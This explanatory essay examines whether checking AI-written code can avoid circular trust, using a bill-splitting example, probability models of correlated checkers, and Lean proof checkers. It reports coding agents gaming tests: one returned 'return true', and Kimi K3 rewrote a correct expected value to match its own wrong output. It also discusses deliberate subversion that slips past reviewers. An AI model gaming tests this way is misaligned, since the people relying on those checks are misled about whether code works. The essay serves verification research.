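# Can the checking of AI-written code avoid circular trust? Independent checkers, diverse models and formal proof

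## How checking AI-written code becomes circular

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can turn a request in ordinary English into a working computer program. Programs contain mistakes whoever writes them, so software teams check them before use. They run tests, which feed a program an input and compare its output with the expected one. In code review, someone other than the author reads a change before it joins the shared code. For a few critical systems, teams prove mathematically that the program meets a written requirement. Language models now do this checking too. If one model writes both a program and its test, the same misunderstanding can shape both, and the test then passes even though the program is wrong. A different checker may help, but it can also be wrong, and so can whatever checks it.

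### How much code models write, and who reads it

The companies that build AI models report the highest shares of AI-written code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Both companies sell coding models and calculated these figures themselves. Estimates for the wider industry are lower. LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, a code-verification firm, in which AI tools accounted for 42% of committed code. A study in *Science*, cited by Fortune (2026), estimated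 that AI wrote about 29% of US Python functions on GitHub.

People still read much of this code, but often without fully understanding it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In it, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check whether it runs and passes its tests. Also, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote. In Sonar's survey, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always check it before committing it.

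*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes that await acceptance into a project) that AI agents had opened on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review. Including those reviewed only by other AI agents, about 84% had no recorded human review. The developer who started the agent may have read the change without commenting, so a missing record does not prove that nobody looked. The share without a review also depends on the kind of project. In projects that also had human-written pull requests, it was 29% for the agents' pull requests and 35% for the human-written ones.

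In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked merged pull requests over time. The share of agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14%, the usual rate for human-written ones, by early 2026. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as an author rereading their own work.

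There are also reasons to expect human reading to work less well here than it used to. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. spinellis.gr's *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* points out that nothing similar forces a reviewer to understand a change that has already passed its automated tests, so the reviewer may approve it, wrongly believing they understand it. The essay also cites automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated systems too much. It applies general psychology to programming and does not measure code reviewers directly.

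### A request, a program and a test

Suppose that somebody asks a model for a function that splits a restaurant bill, with a £10.00 bill among three people as the case in hand. The model writes this function, which works in whole pence, and a test to go with it:

```python
def split_bill(total_pence, people):
    share = round(total_pence / people)
    return [share] * people

def test_split_bill():
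    assert split_bill(1000, 3) == [333, 333, 333]
```

Dividing 1,000 pence by three gives 333.33…, which the function rounds to 333, so each person owes £3.33. The test runs the function on the same bill, compares the result with three shares of 333 pence, and passes. But three shares of £3.33 add up to £9.99, a penny less than the bill.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides every test into four parts: the input, the program under test, the output, and the oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is right. In this test of `split_bill`, the input is the pair of numbers 1,000 and 3, the output is the list of shares that the program returns, and the oracle is the list `[333, 333, 333]` on the last line. The first three parts are usually easy to set up, but the oracle is hard. The paper gives the example of a function for leap years. If the function returns "false"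 for 1900, the oracle can approve that answer only if some source has supplied the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. The paper calls this the oracle's source of authority, meaning what one would cite to defend a verdict.

Nothing outside the model supports the figure 333. The model may have interpreted the request the same way twice, as an instruction to divide and round, or it may have copied the figure from what its own function returns. Mughal and Bilal call the second kind of oracle implementation-derived. It catches later changes to the code but accepts any bug that is already there, and *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that models write more tests that accept a bug when they see the buggy code. In just over half of the studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the oracle used no specification, meaning no statement of what the program must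 do.

More tests from the same source would not catch the penny error. For a £20.00 bill, the function returns three shares of £6.67, which add up to £20.01, and a test that expects £6.67 also passes. A £9.00 bill splits correctly. The test suite can keep growing and still not include a test that adds up the shares.

### Shared mistakes and the regress of checkers

The bill test is an example of circular verification, in which code and check come from the same source and so can contain the same mistake. The same thing happened in an engineering task when the model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used that misreading to work out the results its tests should expect. The program passed those tests but failed four of five independent checks. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) reports this run among 249 in which coding agents submitted wrong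 programs. In 28.5% of them, code and check shared an error or an unvalidated assumption, according to other language models that classified the runs. Tests that left out relevant cases were more common, at 73.1%, so circularity is one of several ways self-checking can fail.

Some companies adopt this arrangement on purpose. StrongDM, which makes access-management and security software, announced in February 2026 that on one of its teams humans neither write nor review the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes how the company keeps descriptions of how customers would use the software, hides them from the coding agents, and has an AI system judge how often the software would serve those customers. Hiding the descriptions makes it harder for the agents to write code that merely fits the test. But if the agents and the judge share a blind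 spot, a class of errors that neither catches, those errors will still get through. According to the article, much of the value of testing comes from the different assumptions a person brings to somebody else's code.

Even if no check were circular, the regress of checkers would remain, because each checker can also make mistakes. Suppose that the restaurant's accountant, who has never seen the code, writes the expected shares. The accountant and the model are unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason. But the accountant can still get a figure wrong, a colleague who reviews the figures can miss the error, and so on. A team can end the regress by declaring the model's own tests final, but the checking is then still circular. Independent checkers address the problem of shared mistakes, but adding another one does not give the regress a stopping point.

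Programmers knew about this regress long before language models, because automated tests are themselves code. A January 2026 post on the ploeh blog, a software developer's site, discusses whether it is "turtles all the way down" and offers an answer from experimental science, which is to run the test before the feature exists and watch it fail. This shows that the test can fail, though the post claims only that it raises one's rational belief in the test. Watching the test fail first helps little in the bill example, because the test contains the wrong figure throughout. It still fails while the function is empty and passes once the model has filled it in.

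Checking can also become circular when a model tests its own checker. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines verifiers, which are programs a model writes to judge proposed solutions to a task, and the self-tests the model then runs on them. Of 16 verifiers that imposed a condition the task did not justify, eight had self-tests that used only solutions meeting that condition, so the tests relied on the same assumption as the verifiers they were meant to check.

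### Honest error and subversion

Specification gaming means satisfying a weak specification with a program that does not do what people intended. StrongDM's agents at one point wrote `return true`, which gives a positive answer to everything, so it passed the tests but did nothing useful. In 12% of the failed runs that Hamdi and colleagues analysed, the agent responded to a discrepancy by changing the test, or its reading of the result, instead of the code. Kimi K3, for example, replaced a correct expected stress value with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. These cases can be described without taking a view on a model's motives, since a process that rewards passing tests will tend to produce passing results. Deliberate subversion goes further, because a person or a model plants a fault and shapes the code so that the checkers will miss it.

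The distinction matters because a remedy for one may fail against the other. If the coding agent cannot read or edit the tests, `return true` becomes a poor strategy and the agent cannot rewrite the expected stress. But the missing penny still goes unnoticed if whoever wrote the protected test also divided and rounded. Using a second model as reviewer has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The reviewer can catch an accidental mistake as long as it does not make the same one. However, an adversary who can study both models can search for a fault that neither detects, and the rate at which the models catch accidental faults is weak evidence of whether that search would succeed.

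### Where a chain of checks could end

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the code meets the specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is what people wanted. The missing penny could be a problem for either, because the person asked only for a way to split a bill. If they had specified that the shares must add up to the bill, the function would break the specification and verification should catch it. If they had specified dividing equally and rounding each share to the nearest penny, the function would meet the specification and the fault would lie in the request.

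A specification is meant to express intent, which is what the people who asked for the software want, whether or not they have written it down. Those people may want different things. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the common assumption that each system has a single true oracle, because one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. For practical purposes, the paper lets "the person (or machine)" who submitted the pull request decide. When a machine submitted it, the process that wrote the code also chooses the oracle.

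Here, checking counts as non-recursive if the chain of checkers ends in something small that people can inspect and that the process under check did not produce. It must be small because nobody carefully reads a hundred thousand lines of test code. People must be able to inspect it because a verdict without visible grounds gives a doubter nothing to examine. If the process under check produced it, the checking is still circular at the last step. Even a chain that meets these conditions leaves a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the result to hold but that the chain does not check. The bill test, for example, assumes that the Python interpreter and the computer's processor do arithmetic properly. Remedies therefore differ in how large their trusted base is and how easily people can examine it, but none eliminates it.

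Separately built checkers are the most familiar remedy. A team compares the program with a reference program of different origin, or has people who never saw the code write tests from the specification. The benefit depends on how separate the origins are. Mughal and Bilal rank an independently developed reference program above a comparison among existing programs, and rank the consensus of several programs generated by one model last. Comparing results with the restaurant's old till software would probably reveal the penny error, but a second function from the same model might well round in the same way. The team has to trust that different origins lead to different mistakes, and that the reference is right where the two programs disagree.

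Using several different models extends an older technique, N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from one specification and a majority vote decides the output. The hope is for failure independence, meaning that one program's failure on an input makes another's failure on it no more likely. The vote can still be wrong if there is a common-mode failure, in which several versions fail on the same input, often from the same cause. If two models out of three divide and round, the vote returns £3.33. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) uses a panel of previously accepted programs as a check, but states that unanimity among them measures "panel agreement, not semantic truth", because accepted programs may share hidden defects.

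Formal proof does not depend on the writer and the checker making different mistakes. Somebody states the requirement in a logical language, as a formal specification, and a model or a person writes a proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker, or kernel, then accepts or rejects each step. The proof may be very long and its author wholly unreliable, since the kernel should reject any bad step. Of the three remedies, this comes closest to resting trust on something small enough to inspect. It still requires trust in the kernel and the formal specification. If the specification requires only equal shares rounded to the nearest penny, the function that loses a penny can be proved correct.

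## What probability theory says about adding checkers

If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. Engineers have long relied on this multiplication for hardware, where parts wear out separately. But software fails because of design mistakes, which separate authors may share. Probability theory can quantify how much shared mistakes raise the chance of failing together, both for programs that run side by side and for checkers that must each approve a change.

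### Why separately written programs fail together

Two authors who work independently can still make the same mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived this from the fact that some inputs cause more programs to fail than others. In the bill example, nearly any function will split £9.00 among three people correctly, but many will get £10.00 wrong. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x when it is picked at random from all the programs that one process could have produced, whether that process is hiring a team or prompting a language model.

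Now take two versions whose authors had no contact. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). The chance that both fail on whatever input arrives next is the average of this over all inputs, E[θ²], where E weights each input by how often it occurs. The variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty of inputs varies, is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging gives the result:

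P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term, E[θ]², is the probability of a joint failure if failures are independent. The variance term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Separately written programs therefore fail independently only in that case, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unreasonable to expect in most applications.

The gap can be large. Suppose θ is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0.0005 on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0005 = 0.005495, or about 0.55%. If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be the square of this, about 0.00003, or one input in 33,000. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.0005², or about 0.0025, which is one input in 400. That is about 83 times the rate under independence, and nearly all of it comes from the hard 1%. Simple multiplication would be right if θ were the same on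 every input.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that when the first version fails on an input, the input is probably a hard one, so the second version is more likely to fail on it too. In the example, the first failure raises the chance of a second from 0.55% to 45.5%.

The same problem affects majority voting. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they used distributions they considered plausible. In one of these, a single version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote needed 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with 5 if failures were independent.

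Voting can also make failure more likely. On an input where 60% of versions fail, a majority of three is wrong 64.8% of the time and a majority of five 68.3%. With enough inputs like this, adding versions eventually makes the whole system less reliable. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the best number of versions was seven. If the specification is wrong about an input, every version that follows it fails on that input, so adding more of them doesn't help.

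Eckhardt and Lee counted any joint failure, even if the two versions gave different wrong answers. A team that finds bugs by comparing the two programs' outputs would notice those cases, so for that team the formula gives an upper limit on how often a wrong answer goes unnoticed. Knight and Leveson observed the predicted clustering in a 1986 experiment. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found the clustering again.

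### What a second method can add

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from one process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the result to versions developed by different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. With AI-written code, the two methods might be two families of models. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

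P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A tend to be hard for B too. If they tend to be easier for B, the covariance is negative, and the two versions fail together less often than independence predicts.

The covariance is hard to make negative, because each method has to do better than usual on the inputs where the other is weak. Suppose B has the same failure rates as A in the earlier example, but its hard 1% of inputs is an entirely different 1%. The two versions then fail together on about one input in 190,000, roughly a sixth of the rate under independence. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, however, joint failure is still about 41 times as frequent as independence predicts. It matches the rate under independence when they share only 1% of their hard inputs, the overlap expected by chance.

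In a 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this for a real system. They report that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two existing sets of programs. It was positive for the Knight–Leveson programs and negative for a second set, which the review describes as rather contrived.

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) applied both results to programs written by people and by 14 language models for three small tasks. On all three tasks, pairs drawn from the model-written programs failed together more often than independence predicts. Pairing a human-written program with a model-written one usually worked better. On one task, some of these mixed pairs failed together less often than independence predicts, which the paper describes as rare. The human programs dated from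 before language models were common, so the result may not apply to programmers who now work with the same models.

Using two methods can bring a smaller benefit even when the covariance is positive. If the methods produce equally reliable programs, a pair with one program from each should on average fail together less often than a pair from one method. But a very different second method may also be much less reliable, and its programs can fail so often on the first method's hard inputs that two programs from the first method would fail together less often. The general advantage does not extend to majority votes among three versions, where Littlewood and colleagues note that three methods can do worse than one.

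All these figures are averages over the programs a method might produce. A particular pair may do much better or worse, so a team still has to test its own pair.

### A series of checkers that must all accept

Checkers often work in sequence. A change has to pass the tests, then an AI reviewer, then perhaps a person, and any of them can reject it. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) analyses such a series under the assumption that the checkers' errors are independent. If a checker accepts a correct program with probability β and a wrong one with probability α, then by Bayes' rule each acceptance multiplies the odds that the program is correct by β/α.

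If 500 of 1,000 programs are correct, a checker that accepts all the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones lets through 150 wrong programs. The check raises the odds that a program is correct from 1 to 3.33, so 76.9% of the accepted programs are correct. A second independent checker with the same acceptance rates leaves 45 wrong programs. After five such checkers, about one wrong program remains, and 99.8% of the accepted programs are correct. As long as each checker is more likely to accept a correct program than a wrong one, enough independent checkers can reach any target short of certainty. The number needed grows slowly as the target rises, because each checker divides the remaining errors by the same factor.

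But the second checker receives only the wrong programs that got past the first, which are not a fresh sample. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) allows for this by giving each error its own α. Suppose that 400 of the 500 wrong programs contain obvious errors, which a checker accepts 15% of the time, and the other 100 contain subtle ones, which it accepts 90% of the time. The first checker still accepts 30% overall, or 150 programs, but 90 of these have subtle errors. The second checker accepts 90 of the 150, or 60%, and the third accepts about 74 of those 90. After five checkers, 59 wrong programs remain, compared with about one if the checkers' errors were independent.

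The share of errors that get past two checkers is E[α²] = E[α]² + Var(α). This is Eckhardt and Lee's formula again, with errors in place of inputs. For k checkers the share is E[α^k]. If p is the proportion of programs that were correct to begin with, and the checkers accept all of those, then the proportion of accepted programs that are correct is:

r_k = p / (p + (1 − p) E[α^k])

Han calculated this for a case where half the programs are correct, a checker accepts 30% of errors on average, and two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. The values of α follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.

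| Number of checks | Accepted programs that are correct, if errors are independent | Accepted programs that are correct, with correlation | Actual failure rate compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | the same |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 3.3 times |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 20 times |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | about 3,000 times |

The two calculations agree for a single check, so a team that measures only one checker can't see the difference between them. They differ for more checks because each further check catches a smaller share of the remaining errors. By Han's formulas, the first check in this example catches 70% of the errors, the second catches 49% of those that remain, and the fifth catches 26%. In the long run, doubling the number of checks divides the failure rate by about three. If the checks were independent, adding just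 two would divide it by about eleven.

### The ceiling set by a blind spot

In the case Han tabulated, reliability keeps rising towards 100%, however slowly. It stops rising if a fraction c of the errors lies in a blind spot that every checker shares. For these errors α is 1, and α^k stays at 1 however large k becomes. For all other errors α^k shrinks towards zero. E[α^k] therefore falls towards c and no further, which gives the highest reliability that any number of checks can reach:

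r_max = p / (p + (1 − p) c)

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 programs are correct and that 5% of the incorrect ones, or 25 programs, pass every checker. Even if the checkers accept every correct program and reject all the other incorrect ones, only 500 of the 525 accepted programs, or about 95.2%, are correct.

The limit rises to 99.4% if the author gets 90% of the programs right instead of half and the blind spot stays at 5% of errors. If the author still gets half right but the blind spot shrinks to 1% of errors, the limit rises to 99.0%. Adding checkers from the same family changes neither the author's accuracy nor the blind spot, so Han recommends changing the model family, or using outside sources of evidence and tools, rather than adding checks.

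*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated four checkers with independent blind spots, rejecting an item if any checker objected. Combining them cut the share of errors that got through from 76% to 40%. The share would have fallen to 24% if the checkers had missed errors only in their blind spots, but they also made occasional mistakes outside them. This was a favourable case, because real checkers may share blind spots.

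### When another check does harm

The ceiling assumes that checkers accept all correct code. Real checkers reject some of it, for example because it is written in an unusual style. Suppose each check in the last example also rejects a random 10% of the correct programs it receives. After 30 checks, only about 21 of the 500 correct programs remain, along with all 25 wrong programs in the blind spot, so more than half of the accepted programs are wrong.

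Another check helps only if, among the programs that passed the earlier checks, correct ones are more likely to pass it than wrong ones. Han gives an example in which a checker accepts 67% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones on average, with both rates varying from program to program. After one check, 69.0% of the accepted programs are correct. This share peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty, whereas a calculation that assumes the checks are independent gives almost 100% after twenty. The share starts to fall at the sixth check because, by Han's formulas, the fifth accepts 75% of the remaining correct programs and 74% of the remaining wrong ones, but the sixth accepts 76% of the correct ones and 78% of the wrong ones.

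As more checks are added, the outcome depends on the correct and faulty programs that nearly always pass. If the faulty ones outnumber the correct ones, most programs that pass a long enough series of checks will be faulty. The checker's average performance does not reveal this, because a checker can be good on average and still miss a few errors almost every time.

Han seems too generous in suggesting that wrongly rejecting correct code only wastes time if the author can keep trying until something passes. If every new attempt comes from the same model, with the same chance of success, and faces the same checkers, the formula for accepted programs doesn't change. Retrying makes it more likely that a program is eventually accepted, but not that the accepted program is correct. It would help if the author learned something from each rejection.

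### How many independent votes a panel contains

Some teams have their checkers vote instead of giving each one a veto. A common way to express correlation among voters is to ask how many independent votes would carry as much information. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n votes is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of a single vote. For m independent votes it is 1/m times that variance. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

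m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 2.3 independent votes. Fifty such reviewers are worth about 3.2, and no panel can exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 3.3 here. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18 votes.

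The formula assumes that all pairs of checkers are about equally correlated. It also doesn't specify how often every checker is wrong at once, which determines the ceiling for a series of checks. Suppose 11.4% of errors always get through and a checker accepts each of the others 21% of the time. The average acceptance rate and the correlation are then both 0.3, as in Han's table, and the results for one and two checks are the same too. But five checks reach only 89.7%, compared with 95.3% in the table, and no number of checks gets past 89.8%. The share of errors that every checker misses can therefore differ greatly between two panels with the same effective number of votes.

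### What the calculations assume

Han's results are mathematical, and the paper tests them only on synthetic data. In one test, Han simulated 4,000 cases, estimated the correlation from eight verdicts on each, and used it to predict the result of five checks. The prediction was 95.4%, against a true value of 95.3%. This shows that the estimation method works when errors behave as the theory assumes, but not whether real checkers' errors behave that way. In July 2026, Han said measurements on real pairs of models were still in progress.

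The most important assumption is that every checker in the series has the same probability, α, of accepting a given error. This fits repeated runs of one checker, or checkers from one family that tend to miss the same errors. A type checker, a human tester and a language model would each need their own probability for each error. The ceiling would then depend on the errors that all three miss, which may be far fewer than any one of them misses. Han also assumes that the verdicts are independent once α is fixed. This may not hold when reviewers can see that a colleague has already approved the change.

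The ceiling is also hard to measure. Two verdicts on each error are enough to estimate the correlation, but not to distinguish errors that always get through from errors that nearly always do. Han compared two simulations, one in which checkers accepted the same 10% of errors every time and one in which they accepted those errors 97% of the time. Only the first has a ceiling, at 91%. With five verdicts per error, their data looked almost the same, and it took fifty to separate them clearly.

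To predict how a checker will handle one model's code, a team has to test it on that model's mistakes. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of errors in their own output, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. The averages also don't apply to deliberate subversion, because an attacker can search for errors with α close to 1.

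These limits don't apply in Aksu's formula if a checker never accepts a wrong program. In that case α is zero for every error, and one acceptance is enough to show that the program is right, regardless of who wrote it. Aksu lists proof checkers among the verifiers that come close to this. But all of these calculations assume that each program is either right or wrong on each input. If nobody has decided who pays the odd penny on a £10.00 bill, neither θ nor α has a definite value for that input.

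## What a small proof checker settles and what it assumes

A proof can be easy to check even if it was hard to find. In a formal proof, every step must follow from earlier ones by a logical rule from a fixed list, and a program can confirm that it does. A proof checker can therefore reject nearly every wrong program, whoever wrote the proof, but only if the checker works correctly and the theorem states the right requirement.

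### Why a proof is more than a second opinion

A formal proof contains every step of the argument for its conclusion, so anyone who doubts it can run a different checker over the whole proof. When a reviewer approves a change, by contrast, the team learns that one more reader found nothing wrong.

Finding a proof is harder than checking one. Barendregt and Wiedijk explain in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that a program can always decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement, but no program can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. A model can search for a proof by any method, including guesswork, because the checker checks only the result. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the mathematician David Hilbert's hope for a mechanical procedure that settles every question failed, but people can still formally verify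 an enormous amount of mathematics and software.

Proofs also cover cases that tests can't reach. *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* (Barendregt, 2007) gives the example of a device with a 17 by 17 grid of switches. It has 2²⁸⁹ possible settings, or about 10⁸⁷, which is too many to test. A proof by induction can cover infinitely many cases in two steps. It shows that a property holds for zero, and that whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the next one.

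### One function, from specification to verdict

Lean is a programming language and also a proof assistant, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. Here is a Lean function that splits a bill without losing a penny, followed by a specification and a proof:

```lean
def splitBill (total people : Nat) : Nat × Nat :=
  (total / people, total % people)

theorem splitBill_correct (total people : Nat) (h : 0 < people) :
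    people * (splitBill total people).1 + (splitBill total people).2 = total ∧
    (splitBill total people).2 < people :=
  ⟨Nat.div_add_mod total people, Nat.mod_lt total h⟩
```

The function returns each person's share and the remainder, both in whole pence. For £10.00 split among three people, it returns 333 and 1.

The specification is the part of the theorem between its name and the final `:=`. It applies to every total and to any number of people above zero. It requires that the shares and the leftover pence add up to the bill, and that there are fewer leftover pence than people. Without the second requirement, a function that charged nobody and returned the whole bill as leftover would meet the specification.

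Each requirement creates a proof obligation, a statement that must be proved before the function counts as verified. The last line of the code proves each one using a theorem from Lean's library. Even if a model had written this line, nobody would need to trust the model.

Lean's kernel then checks the line. As *Construction-Verification* (2026) explains, Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a program of that type. The kernel checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a programmer hasn't used text where a number belongs. For the first obligation, it looks up the library theorem that k × (m / k) + m % k = m for all whole numbers m and k, and substitutes `total` for m and `people` for k. It then replaces `splitBill` with its definition and compares the two equations. They match, so it accepts this half of the proof. It checks the second half the same way, using `h` as the evidence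 that the number of people is above zero.

Now suppose the model had written a function that drops the odd penny and returns `(total / people, 0)`. The two equations would no longer match, and the kernel would reject the proof. Trying other proofs would not help, because for a £10.00 bill split three ways the requirement would be 3 × 333 + 0 = 1,000, which is false. If Lean's logic is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, no valid proof of a false statement exists. Repeated attempts therefore don't give a wrong program more chances to get through, as they would with a fallible reviewer.

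Lean (2026), the project that develops the language, reports a much larger example. A general-purpose AI system, working on its own, converted zlib, a C compression library, into Lean. The result passed the library's tests, and the AI proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, provided the data is within a size limit. A program that stored the data without compressing it could satisfy the same theorem.

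### Designs that keep the trusted program small

Using a machine to check proofs also seems circular, because the proofs are supposed to show that machines work correctly. Barendregt compares this to the chicken and the egg. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who built an early proof-checking system called Automath, answered that the checking program must be small enough for a person to verify its code by hand. This is possible because the logical systems behind mathematics are simple enough that a logician can write one down from memory in a couple of pages.

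By Barendregt and Wiedijk's definition, a proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs. The assistant may use enormous search programs or a language model, as long as it produces a complete low-level proof. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) notes that someone who completely distrusts the proof can write their own checker, and then has to trust only that checker and the logic. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) both work this way.

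Complete proofs take up a lot of memory, which was a serious problem in 1972 for Stanford LCF, a proof checker Robin Milner developed. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* describes Milner's solution for its successor, Edinburgh LCF. The system carried out each step of a proof but stored only the theorems, like a lecturer who wipes a blackboard to make room.

To keep false theorems out, Milner made "theorem" a protected data type. A program can create a value of this type only from an axiom or by calling one of a few functions that apply the rules of logic. One function might take the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and return the theorem "B". These functions form the kernel. Users can write any proof-search program on top of them. A mistake in that program may stop it from finding a proof but can't create a false theorem. The proof assistants HOL and Isabelle use this design.

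An LCF system leaves no proof behind for a second program to check, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel that ran. But *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* points out that neither design guarantees soundness, which means never accepting a false statement. The rules can be wrong. Gordon recalls that HOL's first rules for adding definitions seemed obviously correct until two people independently noticed that the rules allowed contradictions.

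Proof-carrying code applies the same idea to programs from untrusted sources. Necula and Lee (1996) designed it for operating systems in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. The operating system publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read or write. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the operating system checks the proof before running the program. Necula adds in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the receiver needs neither cryptography nor an outside authority. The proof is about the code, so the sender's identity is irrelevant, and a language model can be the supplier without any change to the method. But the proof covers only the policy, so a program that obeys every rule about memory can still split a bill wrongly.

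In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, the trusted part of the system consists of the logic, the safety policy and the checker. Together they take fewer than 2,700 lines of code, about a tenth of what other systems of this kind needed. Code this short can still contain bugs. Wiedijk's *Proof Checking the Proof Checker* cites estimates of about two bugs per thousand lines in production software and about 0.1 in software for space missions. At the first rate, 2,700 lines would contain about five bugs, and at the second they would have roughly a one in four chance of containing at least one. Many bugs would never let a false proof through, but someone still has to read the code to find out whether any would.

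### Verifiers that rely on an automatic solver

Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, require less proof-writing. The programmer states what each function requires and guarantees, and usually supplies an invariant for each loop, which is a fact that stays true on every pass. The tool translates all this into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, usually Z3. If the solver can show that the formulas always hold, the program meets its specification. For a function as simple as `splitBill`, the programmer might write the two requirements and no proof at all.

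The disadvantage is a larger trusted base. The translator and the solver are large programs, and in normal use neither tool produces a proof for a small kernel to check. If the translator drops a condition or the solver wrongly reports success, a faulty program can pass. The checking still isn't circular, because the model that wrote the code did not write the verifier. But a sceptic can't read the whole verifier, as de Bruijn intended.

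Lean users can accept a similar trade-off. Some proofs involve long calculations, which Lean can run as compiled code instead of checking them in the kernel. Lean's reference manual lists axioms that mark such proofs, because they depend on the whole compiler as well as the much smaller kernel. External checkers can't check these proofs because they have no access to Lean's compiler. The size of the trusted base therefore depends on how a proof is written as well as on the tool.

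### The trusted base, layer by layer

A proof connects two mathematical objects, the design of a product and its specification. Barendregt stresses that it doesn't reach the physical product or the behaviour that people want from it. For software, the remaining assumptions fall into layers, and the bill program could fail at any of them:

| Layer | What has to be right | How the bill program could fail |
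|---|---|---|
| Specification | The theorem expresses what people want | The theorem leaves open who pays the odd penny |
| Model of the language | Operations behave as the logic describes them | A proof treats Python's `/` as exact, but Python rounds the result to about 16 digits |
| Kernel | The rules are consistent and the code applies them correctly | The kernel accepts a false equation |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code does | The compiled program returns the wrong leftover |
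| Operating system | It loads the right program and protects its memory | Another program overwrites the share |
| Hardware | The processor calculates correctly | The processor divides wrongly |

The failure in the last row has happened. Barendregt recounts that in 1994 the mathematician T. R. Nicely found a bug in a widely sold Pentium chip. The manufacturer eventually recalled the chips and budgeted $475 million for the recall.

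The bottom three layers affect the bill program whenever somebody uses it. They also affect the kernel when it checks the proof, because the kernel is a program too.

### Verified compilers and second checkers

Several projects have replaced parts of this base with proofs. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in Rocq, comes with a proof that the assembly code it generates behaves as the C program should. The proof applies only to programs whose behaviour the C language defines. Users still have to trust the formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions, and the tools that turn CompCert's source into a working compiler.

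CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of the language ML, deals with that last problem. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source code inside the proof assistant HOL4, so their theorem also covers the compiler's machine code, which they can produce without an unverified compiler.

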